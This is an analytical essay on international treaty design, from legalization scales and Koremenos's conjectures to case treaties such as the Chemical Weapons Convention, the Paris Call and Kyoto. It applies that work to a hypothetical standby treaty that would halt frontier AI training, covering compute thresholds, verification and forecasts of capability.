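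The convention is highly precise overall, although it combines exact rules with a main definition that is a standard. It defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical, unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and its type and quantity suit that purpose. This definition covers chemicals invented after the convention was written, but it depends on intent, which inspectors can't see. So the convention also lists particular chemicals and sets amounts above which parties must declare them or accept inspections. A party may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals, for purposes such as research and protection.

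The Chemical Weapons Convention delegates much of its monitoring to a body it created, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose staff inspect declared sites. A party can also demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another party's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The organization's 41-member executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within twelve hours. Governments gave up a lot of sovereignty on paper by accepting these terms, although no party demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

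The organization has much less power to judge and punish. It can suspend a member's rights, as it did when it took away Syria's vote in 2021, and refer serious cases to the United Nations. A dispute goes to the International Court of Justice only if both sides agree. The convention as a whole therefore rates high on obligation and precision, and moderate to high on delegation.

Its procedure for changing rules depends on the type of change. An amendment to the main articles fails if any party votes against it. If none does, the states that voted for it must still ratify it. A technical change to the annexes needs no ratification. It is approved if the executive council recommends it and no party objects within 90 days. If a party objects, the full membership decides.

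In November 2019, the parties used the technical procedure to add Novichok nerve agents to the list of the most dangerous chemicals, following a 2018 attack with one in Salisbury, England. The change took effect in June 2020. Making Novichoks as weapons was already illegal under the general definition, but the listing brought them under the rules for declarations and inspections.

A halt treaty could likewise ban training that evades its purpose and set an exact compute threshold. The general ban would cover training methods the drafters hadn't foreseen, and the threshold would give inspectors something to measure. Setting a threshold is harder than listing chemicals, though, because the right compute threshold changes over time, while a molecule's toxicity stays the same.

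### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on November 9, 2026, is much less legalized than either treaty. Six governments and ten companies initially signed it, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which noted that the declaration was still open to new endorsements. The next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom added, and nine companies, as it no longer included Sakana AI.

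Three of the five parties to the example treaty therefore signed. The two that matter most, the United States and China, did not, and neither did Google or Meta, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc 2026).

The Paris Call's obligation is low, although its frequent use of the word "commit" might suggest otherwise. Abbott and colleagues note that significant agreements between states are presumed to be binding unless the parties indicate otherwise, and the Paris Call never expressly denies legal force. But its form suggests weak obligation, because companies signed alongside governments and the text has no terms on ratification, entry into force or withdrawal. In several places the signatories only "recognize" that something is valuable or important.

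Even the wording varied somewhat between versions. The Canadian version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the areas that need immediate results. The French version on the Élysée's website, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version add verification. Governments would need a formal procedure to correct a treaty they had already signed.

The declaration is also imprecise. It sets no deadlines and no common limit on computation, capability or risk. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories promise strict compliance with rigorous safety standards, but they let national authorities establish or recognize those standards, so a government with weak standards would have little to comply with.

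The declaration's most concrete promise is that developers will have mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training. A halt would need that ability, but the declaration doesn't specify when a developer must use it and gives nobody else the power to order a shutdown.

Delegation is low as well. The signatories give no international body authority to inspect a laboratory, settle a dispute or change a rule. They recognize the role of an existing international network of AI measurement bodies and want to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation on incidents would help. According to Stanciuc, the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

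| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | High | High | Low for disputes, high for adjusting limits |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | High | High | High for monitoring, moderate for rules, low for disputes |
| Paris Call | Low | Low | Low |

An agreement that starts weak can be strengthened later. The ozone treaties moved from general duties to exact limits in two years, and the Paris Call's common methods of evaluation could later help governments agree on when to activate a halt. But Shaffer and Pollack's *Hard v. Soft Law* argues that soft law and hard law often work against each other. A government that opposed a binding halt could cite the Paris Call as proof that AI risks already had an international response.

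### Is this too narrow a view of law?

All of these grades come from reading formal texts. In *Alternatives to "Legalization"* (2001), the political scientist Martha Finnemore and the legal scholar Stephen Toope argued that this misses much of what law is. They point out that the framework has little room for customary law, which grows out of what states do and what they accept as legally required. For instance, the customary right of self-defense, alongside the UN Charter, shapes how governments use force.

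Finnemore and Toope also question the choice of characteristics. Some areas of international law work well without much precision or delegation. Courts divide the seabed between neighboring countries using the vague standard of what is equitable, and states generally accept the results. Many environmental agreements rely on voluntary compliance and shared information. Finnemore and Toope suggest that the framework really measures "legal bureaucratization".

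Finnemore and Toope's most serious criticism is that Abbott and colleagues describe what legal obligation does but don't explain why anyone feels obliged. They think the account leaves out legitimacy. People are more likely to feel bound by rules that are clear, public, fairly stable and possible to follow, and that they helped make.

Some of the evidence came from the special issue on legalization itself. Ellen Lutz and Kathryn Sikkink compared three areas of human rights law in Latin America and found that compliance was lowest with the rules on torture, which were the most legalized, and highest with norms of democratic government, which were the least legalized. A broad change in what people in the region considered acceptable explained the pattern better than legalization did. Judith Goldstein and Lisa Martin found that more precise trade rules can also backfire, because industries that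 stand to lose from free trade can see their losses more clearly and organize against it.

The Latin American comparison doesn't show that legalization reduces compliance. The rules on torture may be harder to enforce because governments can torture in secret, while a canceled election is public. States may also write stronger rules for the problems where they expect the most violations. But the comparison is evidence against assuming that highly legalized rules guarantee compliance.

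The special issue's editors adapted a remark attributed to Mark Twain in reply, writing that it is admirable to propose new concepts and also admirable, and much less trouble, to criticize other people's. The original article contains a more substantial defense. Abbott and colleagues had called theirs a working definition for empirical research, said they weren't trying to settle what law is, and rejected the idea that more legalization is always better.

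That defense justifies using the scales to compare texts, but it doesn't explain why states feel bound. This could be a particular problem for a standby treaty, because by the time it is activated, the ministers who negotiated it may have left office, and countries that had no part in drafting it may have become important in AI. The text would score the same as it did at signature, even if few of the people who had to obey it still saw it as their own.

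## Do real treaties follow the conjectures?

Governments have signed tens of thousands of treaties, so researchers can check whether the terms match the conjectures. The results are mixed. End dates seem to be more common when states know less about the future, as F1 predicts, but tests in 2005 and 2014 found no such pattern for escape clauses. The evidence contradicts one of the other conjectures, and researchers have hardly tested some of the rest.

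### Eight case studies

The first tests appeared alongside the theory, in the 2001 special issue. Its contributors wrote eight studies on subjects such as trade, aviation, river pollution and prisoners of war, and assessed the conjectures relevant to their cases. Koremenos and colleagues then graded each result on a four-step scale from "supported" to "not supported", using the middle two steps for results that needed qualification.

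Of the studies' 37 results, 25 (nearly 70 percent) clearly supported the conjecture they tested and four (about 11 percent) clearly went against it. The other eight fell in between, with five leaning against the conjecture.

F1 did best, with support from all five studies that addressed it. Koremenos and colleagues cite varied cases on flexibility. Thomas Oatley studied how European governments settled payments among themselves after the Second World War, and found that the rules left some slack in an otherwise binding limit. Walter Mattli studied how companies settle commercial disputes, and wrote that those using new production methods probably prefer flexible procedures. Agreements on trade and air fares let governments respond to economic changes without dismantling the agreements.

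The cases generally supported the conjectures about uncertainty over the state of the world. Ten of the 37 results concerned these conjectures, and nine were clearly positive. The exception was the postwar aviation case discussed earlier.

The conjectures about enforcement did worse. M1 is the claim that states restrict membership more when the temptation to cheat is stronger, and all three studies that addressed it contradicted it. Mitchell and Keilbach pointed out that a country suffering from a neighbor's pollution wants the polluter inside the agreement, so keeping it out would be self-defeating. Koremenos and colleagues had seen exclusion as a way to punish cheats, but they concede that states rarely expel one another.

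### Why five out of five is weaker than it looks

The contributors discussed only the conjectures that their research bore on most directly. They therefore counted a flexible agreement on an uncertain subject in favor of F1, but might never have discussed a rigid one. Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge this risk of selection bias. They had asked contributors to look out for negative results and had written the conjectures before the case studies began. They think a large majority of positive results still shows that a factor influences design in some circumstances.

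Even that modest conclusion needs care, because nearly all treaties are flexible in some way. Koremenos later found some kind of flexibility in 96 percent of a random sample of 234 agreements. Even if uncertainty had no effect, five agreements picked at random would all be flexible about 82 percent of the time (0.96⁵). The five studies are therefore useful mainly as evidence of why governments wanted flexibility. Thompson found little such evidence in the 2001 volume, because most of its contributors described the finished institutions and said little about the bargaining that produced them.

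Duffield criticized the choice of cases in more detail. Five of the eight studies were about economics, three of them about trade. The two on security covered prisoners of war and the admission of new members to NATO, neither of which is closely related to arms control. Only one study dealt with the environment, and none dealt with human rights.

Some of the studies also weren't about governments designing an institution. Mattli examined how companies choose among arbitration services that already exist. Robert Pahre examined why governments negotiate trade deals with several countries at once, a practice he admitted does not meet the project's definition of an institution. Two other studies consisted mainly of mathematical models. Duffield concluded that at best two or three of the eight could offer a systematic test.

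He also questioned particular results, including those for M2, the claim that states restrict membership more when they are unsure what others want. Andrew Kydd's study of NATO counted as support, but Kydd had assumed different levels of uncertainty in a model rather than measured them. Morrow's study of treaties on prisoners of war also counted as support, although any state could join those treaties by ratifying them.

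Nine of the sixteen conjectures appeared in two studies or fewer. Duffield found consistent support for only one of the other seven, F1. F1 therefore has the best record in the volume, but that record rests on a handful of cases that were not chosen at random.

### A random sample of treaties

Koremenos dealt with the selection problem by drawing treaties at random from the United Nations Treaty Series, which held more than 50,000 agreements. She listed the agreements under the UN's subject headings for economics, the environment, human rights and security, shuffled each list, and checked the agreements in order to see which qualified. She left out agreements that only arranged future negotiations, those between one state and an international organization, and those too vague for anyone to tell whether a party had complied.

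At least two trained coders then read each agreement separately and answered more than 500 questions about its terms. In a 2009 working paper, Koremenos reports that they disagreed on about 4 percent of the quantitative questions on average, and that she settled the differences with them.

In 2005, Koremenos tested her model of end dates on about 145 of these agreements, and the results matched its predictions. But uncertainty did not predict whether an agreement had an escape clause or a withdrawal clause. F1 as originally written covers all three terms, so the test supported only part of it.

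Even the positive result depends on how Koremenos measured uncertainty, which she graded by subject rather than for each treaty. Security and environmental agreements counted as low in uncertainty, although according to Thompson, agreements on reducing pollution counted as high.

Grading uncertainty for a whole subject at once makes its effect hard to separate from the effects of other differences between subjects. Economic agreements have end dates more often than environmental ones, which could be because economic conditions are more uncertain or because many economic agreements, such as loans, have a natural end.

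Koremenos later used a finer method, in which people trained in theories of cooperation researched the background of each agreement and decided which problems the parties had faced. They worked separately from the coders who recorded each agreement's terms, so that neither group would adjust its findings to fit the other's. Here are the 2009 paper's figures for the share of agreements with each problem.

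| Problem | Economics | Environment | Human rights | Security | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the state of the world | 80% | 48% | 43% | 68% | 66% |
| Uncertainty about behavior | 1% | 28% | 52% | 8% | 15% |
| Uncertainty about preferences | 0% | 0% | 37% | 20% | 10% |
| Enforcement problem | 29% | 20% | 30% | 24% | 27% |
| Distribution problem | 14% | 24% | 67% | 32% | 28% |
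| Number of agreements | 71 | 25 | 24 | 25 | 145 |

The new grades imply that 17 of the 25 security agreements and 12 of the 25 environmental ones involved uncertainty about the state of the world. If the new grades are right, the old blanket grade of "low" was wrong for more than half of these 50 agreements.

It's hard to tell which way such errors would push the result. Random grading mistakes usually hide a real relationship, so F1 could hold better than the 2005 test suggested. But mistakes that vary with a treaty's subject can create a relationship that isn't there.

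A 1974 agreement between Denmark and Sweden shows what the first method could miss. The two countries wanted to reduce pollution in the Øresund, the strait between them, but didn't know how much waste was entering the water, how much the strait could take without permanent damage, or where the water was renewed slowly. The answers would affect what each country had to pay.

The Øresund case also exposes a weakness in the newer method. The coders explained why they found uncertainty, and mentioned that the treaty left it to a joint commission to define the vulnerable areas. But a commission is one of the terms that uncertainty is supposed to explain. If coders treat it as evidence of uncertainty, the two will be correlated partly because of the coding. Koremenos told the coders to consider only the treaty's substantive goals when they identified the problem, but in this case they seem to have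 considered its terms as well.

### How much depends on the measure

Another test in the 2009 paper shows how sensitive such results can be. When states can't foresee everything, they may write an incomplete agreement and let a court or arbitrator fill the gaps. States with more complete agreements should therefore send fewer disputes to third parties.

Koremenos measured completeness by the complexity of the problem, the precision and length of the text, and whether it had annexes or referred to other agreements. When she added these measures together, the correlation with third-party dispute settlement was −0.027, which is practically zero. The correlation was a substantial −0.451 when she combined them by factor analysis, a statistical method for finding what several measures have in common.

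She took the second figure as strong support, because a more accurate measure should show a larger effect. That reasoning is sound if the second measure is more accurate. But a larger effect can't prove the measure is more accurate, since an inaccurate one can also produce a larger effect.

In other work with the same sample, Koremenos found that nearly half of the agreements delegate some task to a third party, most often settling disputes. Delegation was more common when there were more parties and when they faced enforcement problems or uncertainty. It made no difference whether a superpower had signed. These results fit the conjectures that centralization rises with uncertainty (C2), the number of actors (C3) and the temptation to cheat (C4), although delegation is only one kind of centralization.

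### Earlier agreements between the same states

Duffield had complained that the framework ignored existing institutions. He argued that creating an institution takes considerable resources, so states that already have a suitable one may use it instead. In 2014, the political scientists Mark Copelovitch and Tonya Putnam reanalyzed 101 bilateral agreements to test whether past cooperation also changes the terms of new ones.

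They found that high uncertainty made an end date more likely, as F1 predicts, but only if the two states had earlier agreements. In those cases it raised the probability by about 44 percentage points, which would take it from, say, 40 percent to 84 percent.

A possible explanation is that states with a record of cooperation expect renegotiation to succeed, so an end date gives them a chance to adjust the terms without much risk of losing the agreement. States that have never dealt with each other may be just as uncertain but more worried that new talks would fail. This would fit Koremenos's model, in which an end date is less attractive when the agreement is harder to renegotiate. Whatever the reason, the finding means that uncertainty alone does not predict an end date. Because the sample included only bilateral agreements, we also can't tell from it whether two states with no past dealings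 would have the same effect on a treaty with many parties.

Copelovitch and Putnam's sample has too few escape clauses to reliably detect even a moderate effect of uncertainty in either direction. Only four of the 101 agreements had one, and none of the four was in the high-uncertainty group. This could easily be chance, so it is only weak evidence against F1. If a third of the agreements had been in the high-uncertainty group, four escape clauses scattered at random would all have fallen outside it about 19 percent of the time. If half had been, the figure would be 6 percent.

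The subjects Koremenos sampled make this problem worse. Her economic agreements came from the UN headings for monetary matters, investment, finance and agricultural commodities. That list had no separate heading for trade, which has the best-known escape clauses. In an early version of the sample with 149 agreements, only 5.4 percent of the economic ones had an escape clause.

### The larger sample

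By 2016, Koremenos had expanded the sample to 234 agreements. She reports that the typical agreement has an end date and a withdrawal clause but no escape clause. All but about nine of the agreements (96 percent) are flexible in some way. Because they differ so little in whether they are flexible, researchers have to ask which kind of flexibility they have.

Koremenos similarly argues in *(Re)discovering the continent* that each flexible term responds to its own set of problems, and that one can't replace another. End dates deal with uncertainty about how an agreement will divide the gains. She explains escape and withdrawal clauses separately, including details such as whether a state must prove its need or how much notice it must give.

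This revision could explain the null result on escape clauses. If they address a different mix of problems, uncertainty alone needn't predict them. But accepting the revision means abandoning the broad version of F1, in which uncertainty leads to flexibility of any kind. The revision also fits poorly with the 2001 framework, which treated many design features as possible substitutes for each other.

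Revising a theory after seeing the data is reasonable, but the revised version needs a fresh test. When a case study led Koremenos and colleagues to modify a conjecture in 2001, they called the new version exploratory until it fitted several other cases.

Koremenos also changed her mind about C1, the claim that centralization rises with uncertainty about behavior. She now argues that states don't necessarily need a central body when they can't tell what their partners are doing. Informal ways of settling disputes can help with that problem, but states need formal ones when they are strongly tempted to cheat.

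The security agreements in the sample are the most relevant to a halt treaty, but they vary widely. An intergovernmental organization takes part in monitoring 63 percent of the disarmament agreements, compared with less than a quarter of the other security agreements. Formal punishments are much less common in security agreements than in economic or human rights agreements, almost half of which have them. Coders found uncertainty about behavior in only 8 percent of the security agreements (see the earlier table), which would be surprisingly low for arms control alone. An average for all security agreements may therefore be a poor guide to a treaty whose parties would worry about secret violations.

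### What negotiators wanted at Kyoto

A correlation between uncertainty and flexibility doesn't show that one led to the other. Thompson therefore looked at how governments negotiated the climate treaties. If F1 is right about their reasons, negotiators should have worried about uncertainty, considered flexibility as a remedy, and bargained over what form it would take. He checked this against conference bulletins, government documents and interviews, mostly with participants.

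The record up to the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 largely fits the conjectures. Governments didn't know how severe global warming would be, how it would affect particular regions, or what different policies would cost. Advisers in the United States recommended flexible policies for this reason, and Britain's environment minister wanted to be able to review the targets because "future events may change".

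The protocol set targets for five-year periods, after which governments could renegotiate them. It also provided for reviews based on the latest science, which every delegation's proposal had called for. Countries could meet their targets by cutting emissions at home, planting forests, paying for projects abroad or buying credits from each other. Thompson calls this choice of methods "means flexibility" and notes that earlier work on treaty design had overlooked it.

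He also considered whether governments had simply wanted a cheaper treaty. Cost mattered to nearly all of them, but it doesn't explain the European Union's position. The EU accepted the deepest cut of any major party, 8 percent, and argued for limits on emissions trading and forest credits, even though trading and credits would have made the cut cheaper.

The explanation worked less well after Kyoto. At meetings in Bonn and Marrakesh in 2001, governments made the rules even more flexible by setting no numerical limit on emissions trading and allowing more credit for forests and farmland. Scientific and economic uncertainty was still considerable, so the final texts alone would appear to give F1 further support.

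The negotiating record points to other reasons. By then, governments had a clearer idea of what compliance would cost, and those facing the highest costs pushed hardest for flexibility. The new rules reduced the average cut in emissions from 5.2 percent to about 2 percent. The EU opposed many of the changes but had to give way.

Its weakness came partly from the protocol's rule on entry into force. Industrialized countries responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's emissions had to ratify. The United States, with 36.1 percent, had announced that it would not, so the protocol could not take effect if other countries with more than 8.9 percent also stayed out. Russia had 17.4 percent and could block the protocol alone. It threatened not to ratify and had its limit on forest credits raised from 17.6 million to 33 million tons of carbon a year.

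The talks also showed that governments can exaggerate uncertainty. Saudi Arabia repeatedly asked for more time to study the economic costs and environmental effects before negotiations began. As a binding treaty came closer, oil exporters and large users of fossil fuels increasingly stressed what scientists didn't know. A researcher who measures uncertainty by what delegates say could therefore be measuring their opposition to the treaty.

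This is only one case, but Thompson chose it because earlier statistical work suggested that F1 should hold there. The first phase adds evidence about motives, which the statistical tests lack. The second phase gives reason for caution about those tests, because a treaty on an uncertain subject can be flexible for reasons that have little to do with F1.

### What the framework leaves out

Russia's success is consistent with one of Duffield's main objections. He argued that the framework neglects power, even though six of the eight case studies involved disputes over how to divide the gains, where power is likely to matter most. He also thought it should include states' interests and ideas. For example, beliefs about how the world works affect which solutions negotiators consider.

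Koremenos and colleagues had already replied to the point about power. Leaving out a cause distorts the other results only if it is correlated with the causes included, and they saw no reason to expect this of power. For instance, uncertainty about the climate comes from nature and technology, not from the power of the United States.

That reply works better for uncertainty about the state of the world than for the other causes. Duffield pointed out that power can make distribution and enforcement problems more or less severe, because it affects how much a state loses when others gain an advantage or cheat. This objection therefore applies more strongly to tests of F2 and C4 than to tests of F1. Even for F1, the climate talks show that powerful states can obtain flexibility for their own reasons.

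Kucik's study of trade agreements suggests that domestic politics may be another omission. Koremenos and colleagues let their contributors bring in domestic politics where it seemed useful, but had no general theory of it. In later work, Koremenos also takes governments' goals as given and considers only which terms would serve them.

Wendt's *Driving with the Rearview Mirror* (2001) made a broader version of the same complaint, arguing that the project had not compared its explanations with rival ones. Koremenos and colleagues replied that they could test their conjectures directly against the evidence, and that if they had presented the rival theories themselves and those theories had lost, critics would have accused them of rigging the comparison. That is a fair practical point, but it leaves open whether another theory would explain the same treaties better.

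Koremenos and colleagues briefly tested one of Wendt's alternatives. He suggested that in areas such as human rights, governments choose terms because they seem right and so prefer rigid rules. He noted, for example, that nobody gets an exemption for mass murder. Koremenos and colleagues replied that 24 percent of the human rights agreements in the early sample had escape clauses, more than four times the share among economic agreements.

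Both sides have a point. Governments evidently want a way out of some human rights duties, but the covenant discussed earlier never lets them suspend the bans on torture and slavery, which are the kind of limit Wendt had in mind.

### Can past choices guide new ones?

Wendt's most important objection, and the source of his title, was that explaining institutions is a different task from making them. A designer has to decide what to do next, and so needs to know which arrangements work and which goals are worth pursuing. A theory that explains what governments have usually chosen in the past doesn't provide either kind of knowledge.

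Koremenos and colleagues agreed that researchers should study effectiveness and values, but they rejected the comparison to driving by the rearview mirror. They argued that designers learn from experience by keeping arrangements that work and changing those that don't. The conjectures also assume that states choose terms because they are effective, so accurate predictions of real treaties would be indirect evidence for that assumption.

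However, this is very indirect evidence that the clauses work. European doctors bled patients with fevers for centuries. A theory that predicted exactly when they would do it would have been a good theory of doctors' behavior, but it wouldn't have shown that bleeding cured anyone. Governments could likewise keep putting a clause into a certain kind of treaty because earlier treaties had it, or because their lawyers expect it.

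The argument from experience is stronger where governments have used a term often and could see and learn from the results. Koremenos and colleagues mention commercial arbitration, which grew because it settled some disputes better than the alternatives, and the convention on salt pollution in the Rhine, which won French and German support for Dutch efforts to limit the pollution.

Koremenos's random sample doesn't settle the matter either. Its coders relied on the texts of agreements, so it can show which terms governments agreed to, but not whether states with well-matched terms complied more than others. The sample also includes only agreements that states concluded, so it would miss any cases where governments failed to agree because they chose the wrong terms or because no terms would have satisfied them. Koremenos and colleagues recognized this problem in 2001, and Koremenos devotes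 an appendix of her 2016 book to it, using the lack of cooperation between the United States and Cuba as an example.

So the tests are a better guide to what governments are likely to accept than to what will work. That is still useful to a drafter, because a treaty needs signatories to work.

### The support for each conjecture

The ratings below combine the 2001 results with the later evidence. "Moderate" means at least two kinds of evidence, such as case studies and a statistical test, agree. "Weak" means the support comes from a few case studies, some of them disputed. No conjecture is rated "strong". The second column gives the number of case studies that clearly supported the conjecture, out of all that addressed it.

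| Conjecture | 2001 studies | Later evidence or objections | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1: Flexibility rises with uncertainty about the state of the world | 5 of 5 | End dates fit, but escape and withdrawal clauses did not in 2005; the climate talks fit until 1997 | Moderate for end dates, weak for other terms |
| F2: Flexibility rises with the distribution problem | 3 of 4 | Agreements without an end date took longer to negotiate | Moderate |
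| F3: Flexibility falls as the number of actors rises | 1 of 1 | – | Weak |
| C1: Centralization rises with uncertainty about behavior | 2 of 3 | Koremenos now doubts it | Mixed |
| C2: Centralization rises with uncertainty about the state of the world | 2 of 3 | Delegation is more common when parties face uncertainty | Moderate |
| C3: Centralization rises with the number of actors | 2 of 2 | Delegation is more common with more parties | Moderate |
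| C4: Centralization rises with the enforcement problem | 2 of 4 | Delegation is more common when parties are tempted to cheat | Moderate |
| V1: Each state's control falls as the number of actors rises | 0 of 1 | – | One case against |
| V2: Control is more unequal when contributions are more unequal | 0 of 1, with one qualified success | Where power is unequal, one-sided monitoring and punishment are common but weighted voting is not | Mixed |
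| V3: Each state's control rises with uncertainty about the state of the world | 2 of 2 | – | Weak |
| M1: Membership is more restricted when the enforcement problem is worse | 0 of 3 | – | Contradicted |
| M2: Membership is more restricted when preferences are uncertain | 2 of 2 | Duffield disputes both results | Weak |
| M3: Membership is wider when the distribution problem is worse | 2 of 3 | Duffield disputes both clear successes | Weak |
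| S1: Scope widens as the number of actors rises | Not tested | – | None |
| S2: Scope widens with the distribution problem | 1 of 2 | – | Weak |
| S3: Scope widens with the enforcement problem | 1 of 1 | Treaties usually add punishments when cooperation needs them | Moderate |

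## What kind of cooperation problem is an AI training halt?

The conjectures predict different terms for different problems, so applying them to a standby halt treaty requires judging how severe each problem would be in each phase. In the dormant phase, the parties owe each other little more than reports, and a government gains little by cheating. In the active phase, they give up training that could be very valuable, and they know much better who is ahead.

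The grades below are rough judgments, because the theory has no scale for most of its variables. They apply to the example treaty.

| Variable | Dormant phase | Active phase | Main disagreement among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the state of the world | Very high | High | Whether gains on tests carry over to real research |
| Uncertainty about behavior | Moderate | High | How many chips a country could hide |
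| Uncertainty about preferences | High | Moderate | Whether either leading government fears AI enough to stop |
| Enforcement problem | Low | Very high | Whether one secret training run could give a lasting lead |
| Distribution problem | Moderate | High | How large the American lead is, and whether it is growing |
| Number of actors | Two that matter most | Two at first, then more | How soon other countries could catch up |

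### When dangerous capability arrives

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

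If the treaty stayed dormant for five years, time horizons would double almost 17 times at that rate. This roughly hundred-thousandfold increase would turn 27 hours into about 1,400 years of full-time work. The calculation shows how much could change between when the drafters choose a threshold and when anyone applies it. It is not a forecast, since few trends hold for that long.

The pace is uncertain. Cotra noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Five years at that rate would bring fewer than ten doublings, or an increase of less than about a thousandfold. But a new technique can change the pace suddenly. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, came out in September 2024. Since then, the top score on an index that the research group Epoch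 AI compiles from many tests has risen by 14 points a year. Models without that technique improved by 6 points a year. Negotiators who relied on the trend in early 2024 would have planned for slower progress than what followed.

One rough gauge of uncertainty, which Duffield found missing from the theory, is how often well-informed forecasters change their minds. In 2026 they did so repeatedly. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research that year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) estimated that progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) reported little change in forecasts. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected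 AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. They attribute a 1.7-fold speedup to AI itself. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

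That estimate is hard for outsiders to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. This matters for a treaty because some parties would be more uncertain than others. An American official might be able to ask Anthropic for the redacted pages, but a Chinese or Dutch negotiator could not.

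Other experts doubt that test results reveal much about real research. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Naam compared extrapolations of METR's task-length measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, 2026). At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

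With a doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 amounts to only about a year and a half of progress. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, which would make the delay longer. For the drafters, the dispute is roughly over whether the dangerous period begins in 2027 or some years later, and a standby treaty has to work in both cases.

A halt treaty would be a clear exception to Koremenos's early grading of security agreements as low in this kind of uncertainty.

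### How long safety work takes and how fast a threshold ages

Nobody knows how long a halt would have to last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the full version of MIRI's draft, proposes a halt until researchers can build superintelligence safely, which it says could take decades. It is also unclear how anyone would recognize that the work was finished, which Finke calls an open problem.

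Activation would remove some of the uncertainty. The parties would know what had frightened them and how capable the existing models were. They still wouldn't know how long the halt had to last, and the threshold would become more outdated as algorithms improved.

The following table shows what happens to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold over five years at three invented rates of improvement. The last column builds on the earlier example, in which 10,000 H100 chips reached 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days.

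| Yearly fall in the computation needed for a given capability | What a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would match after five years | Threshold that would keep the original limit on capability | Chips needed to reach that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | A run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP today | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | About 310 |
| Threefold | A run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP today | 4 × 10²² FLOP | About 40 |
| Tenfold | A run of 10³⁰ FLOP today | 10²⁰ FLOP | Less than one |

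The drafters don't know which row is closest to the truth, and they can't be sure of the starting point either. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, so they propose a much lower ban, at 10²⁴ FLOP, with approval and monitoring for anything above 10²² FLOP. They estimate that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its R1 model, so the ban would already cover models of that size.

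### What the parties can see

The same table shows why uncertainty about behavior is worse in the active phase. Scher and colleagues consider verification practical because frontier training takes thousands of specialized chips. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips needs a large building and a lot of electricity. If the parties had to lower the threshold to keep up with better algorithms, inspectors might have to look for a cluster of 40 chips. Research on algorithms is even harder to observe, and the draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to monitor it.

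Governments already have trouble keeping track of chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, despite American export controls. At $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips, enough for ten clusters of the size in the example. The Chinese government may know where they are, but foreign inspectors would have to find them.

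In the dormant phase, the parties have less to hide. A company can legally train a large model as long as its government reports the run, and many developers announce their models anyway. The list of chip clusters is the exception, because a government that expected to cheat during a halt would have to leave some chips off its declarations years earlier. Mistakes in dormant-phase reports could therefore matter more later than they seem to at the time.

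### What Washington and Beijing want

Public statements give little indication of what the US or Chinese government would accept. At the September summit, President Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", while Xi Jinping called for AI to remain "under human control", according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills 2026).

Xi's words would equally suit a government that fears losing control of AI and one that is behind and wants its rival to slow down. Trump may see little danger, or he may see some but not want to weaken his bargaining position by admitting it.

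The United States and China differed even in how they announced their new AI dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House, which uses Trump's preferred term "super intelligence" for AI, said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". China's State Council called it an AI dialogue and said "in November". The White House had said that the two leaders agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Neither announcement, as quoted, mentions a limit on training.

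Koremenos and colleagues write that in the later Cold War, the superpowers knew a lot about each other's forces but were unsure of each other's intentions. Governments in a training halt would be unsure of each other's capabilities as well as their intentions.

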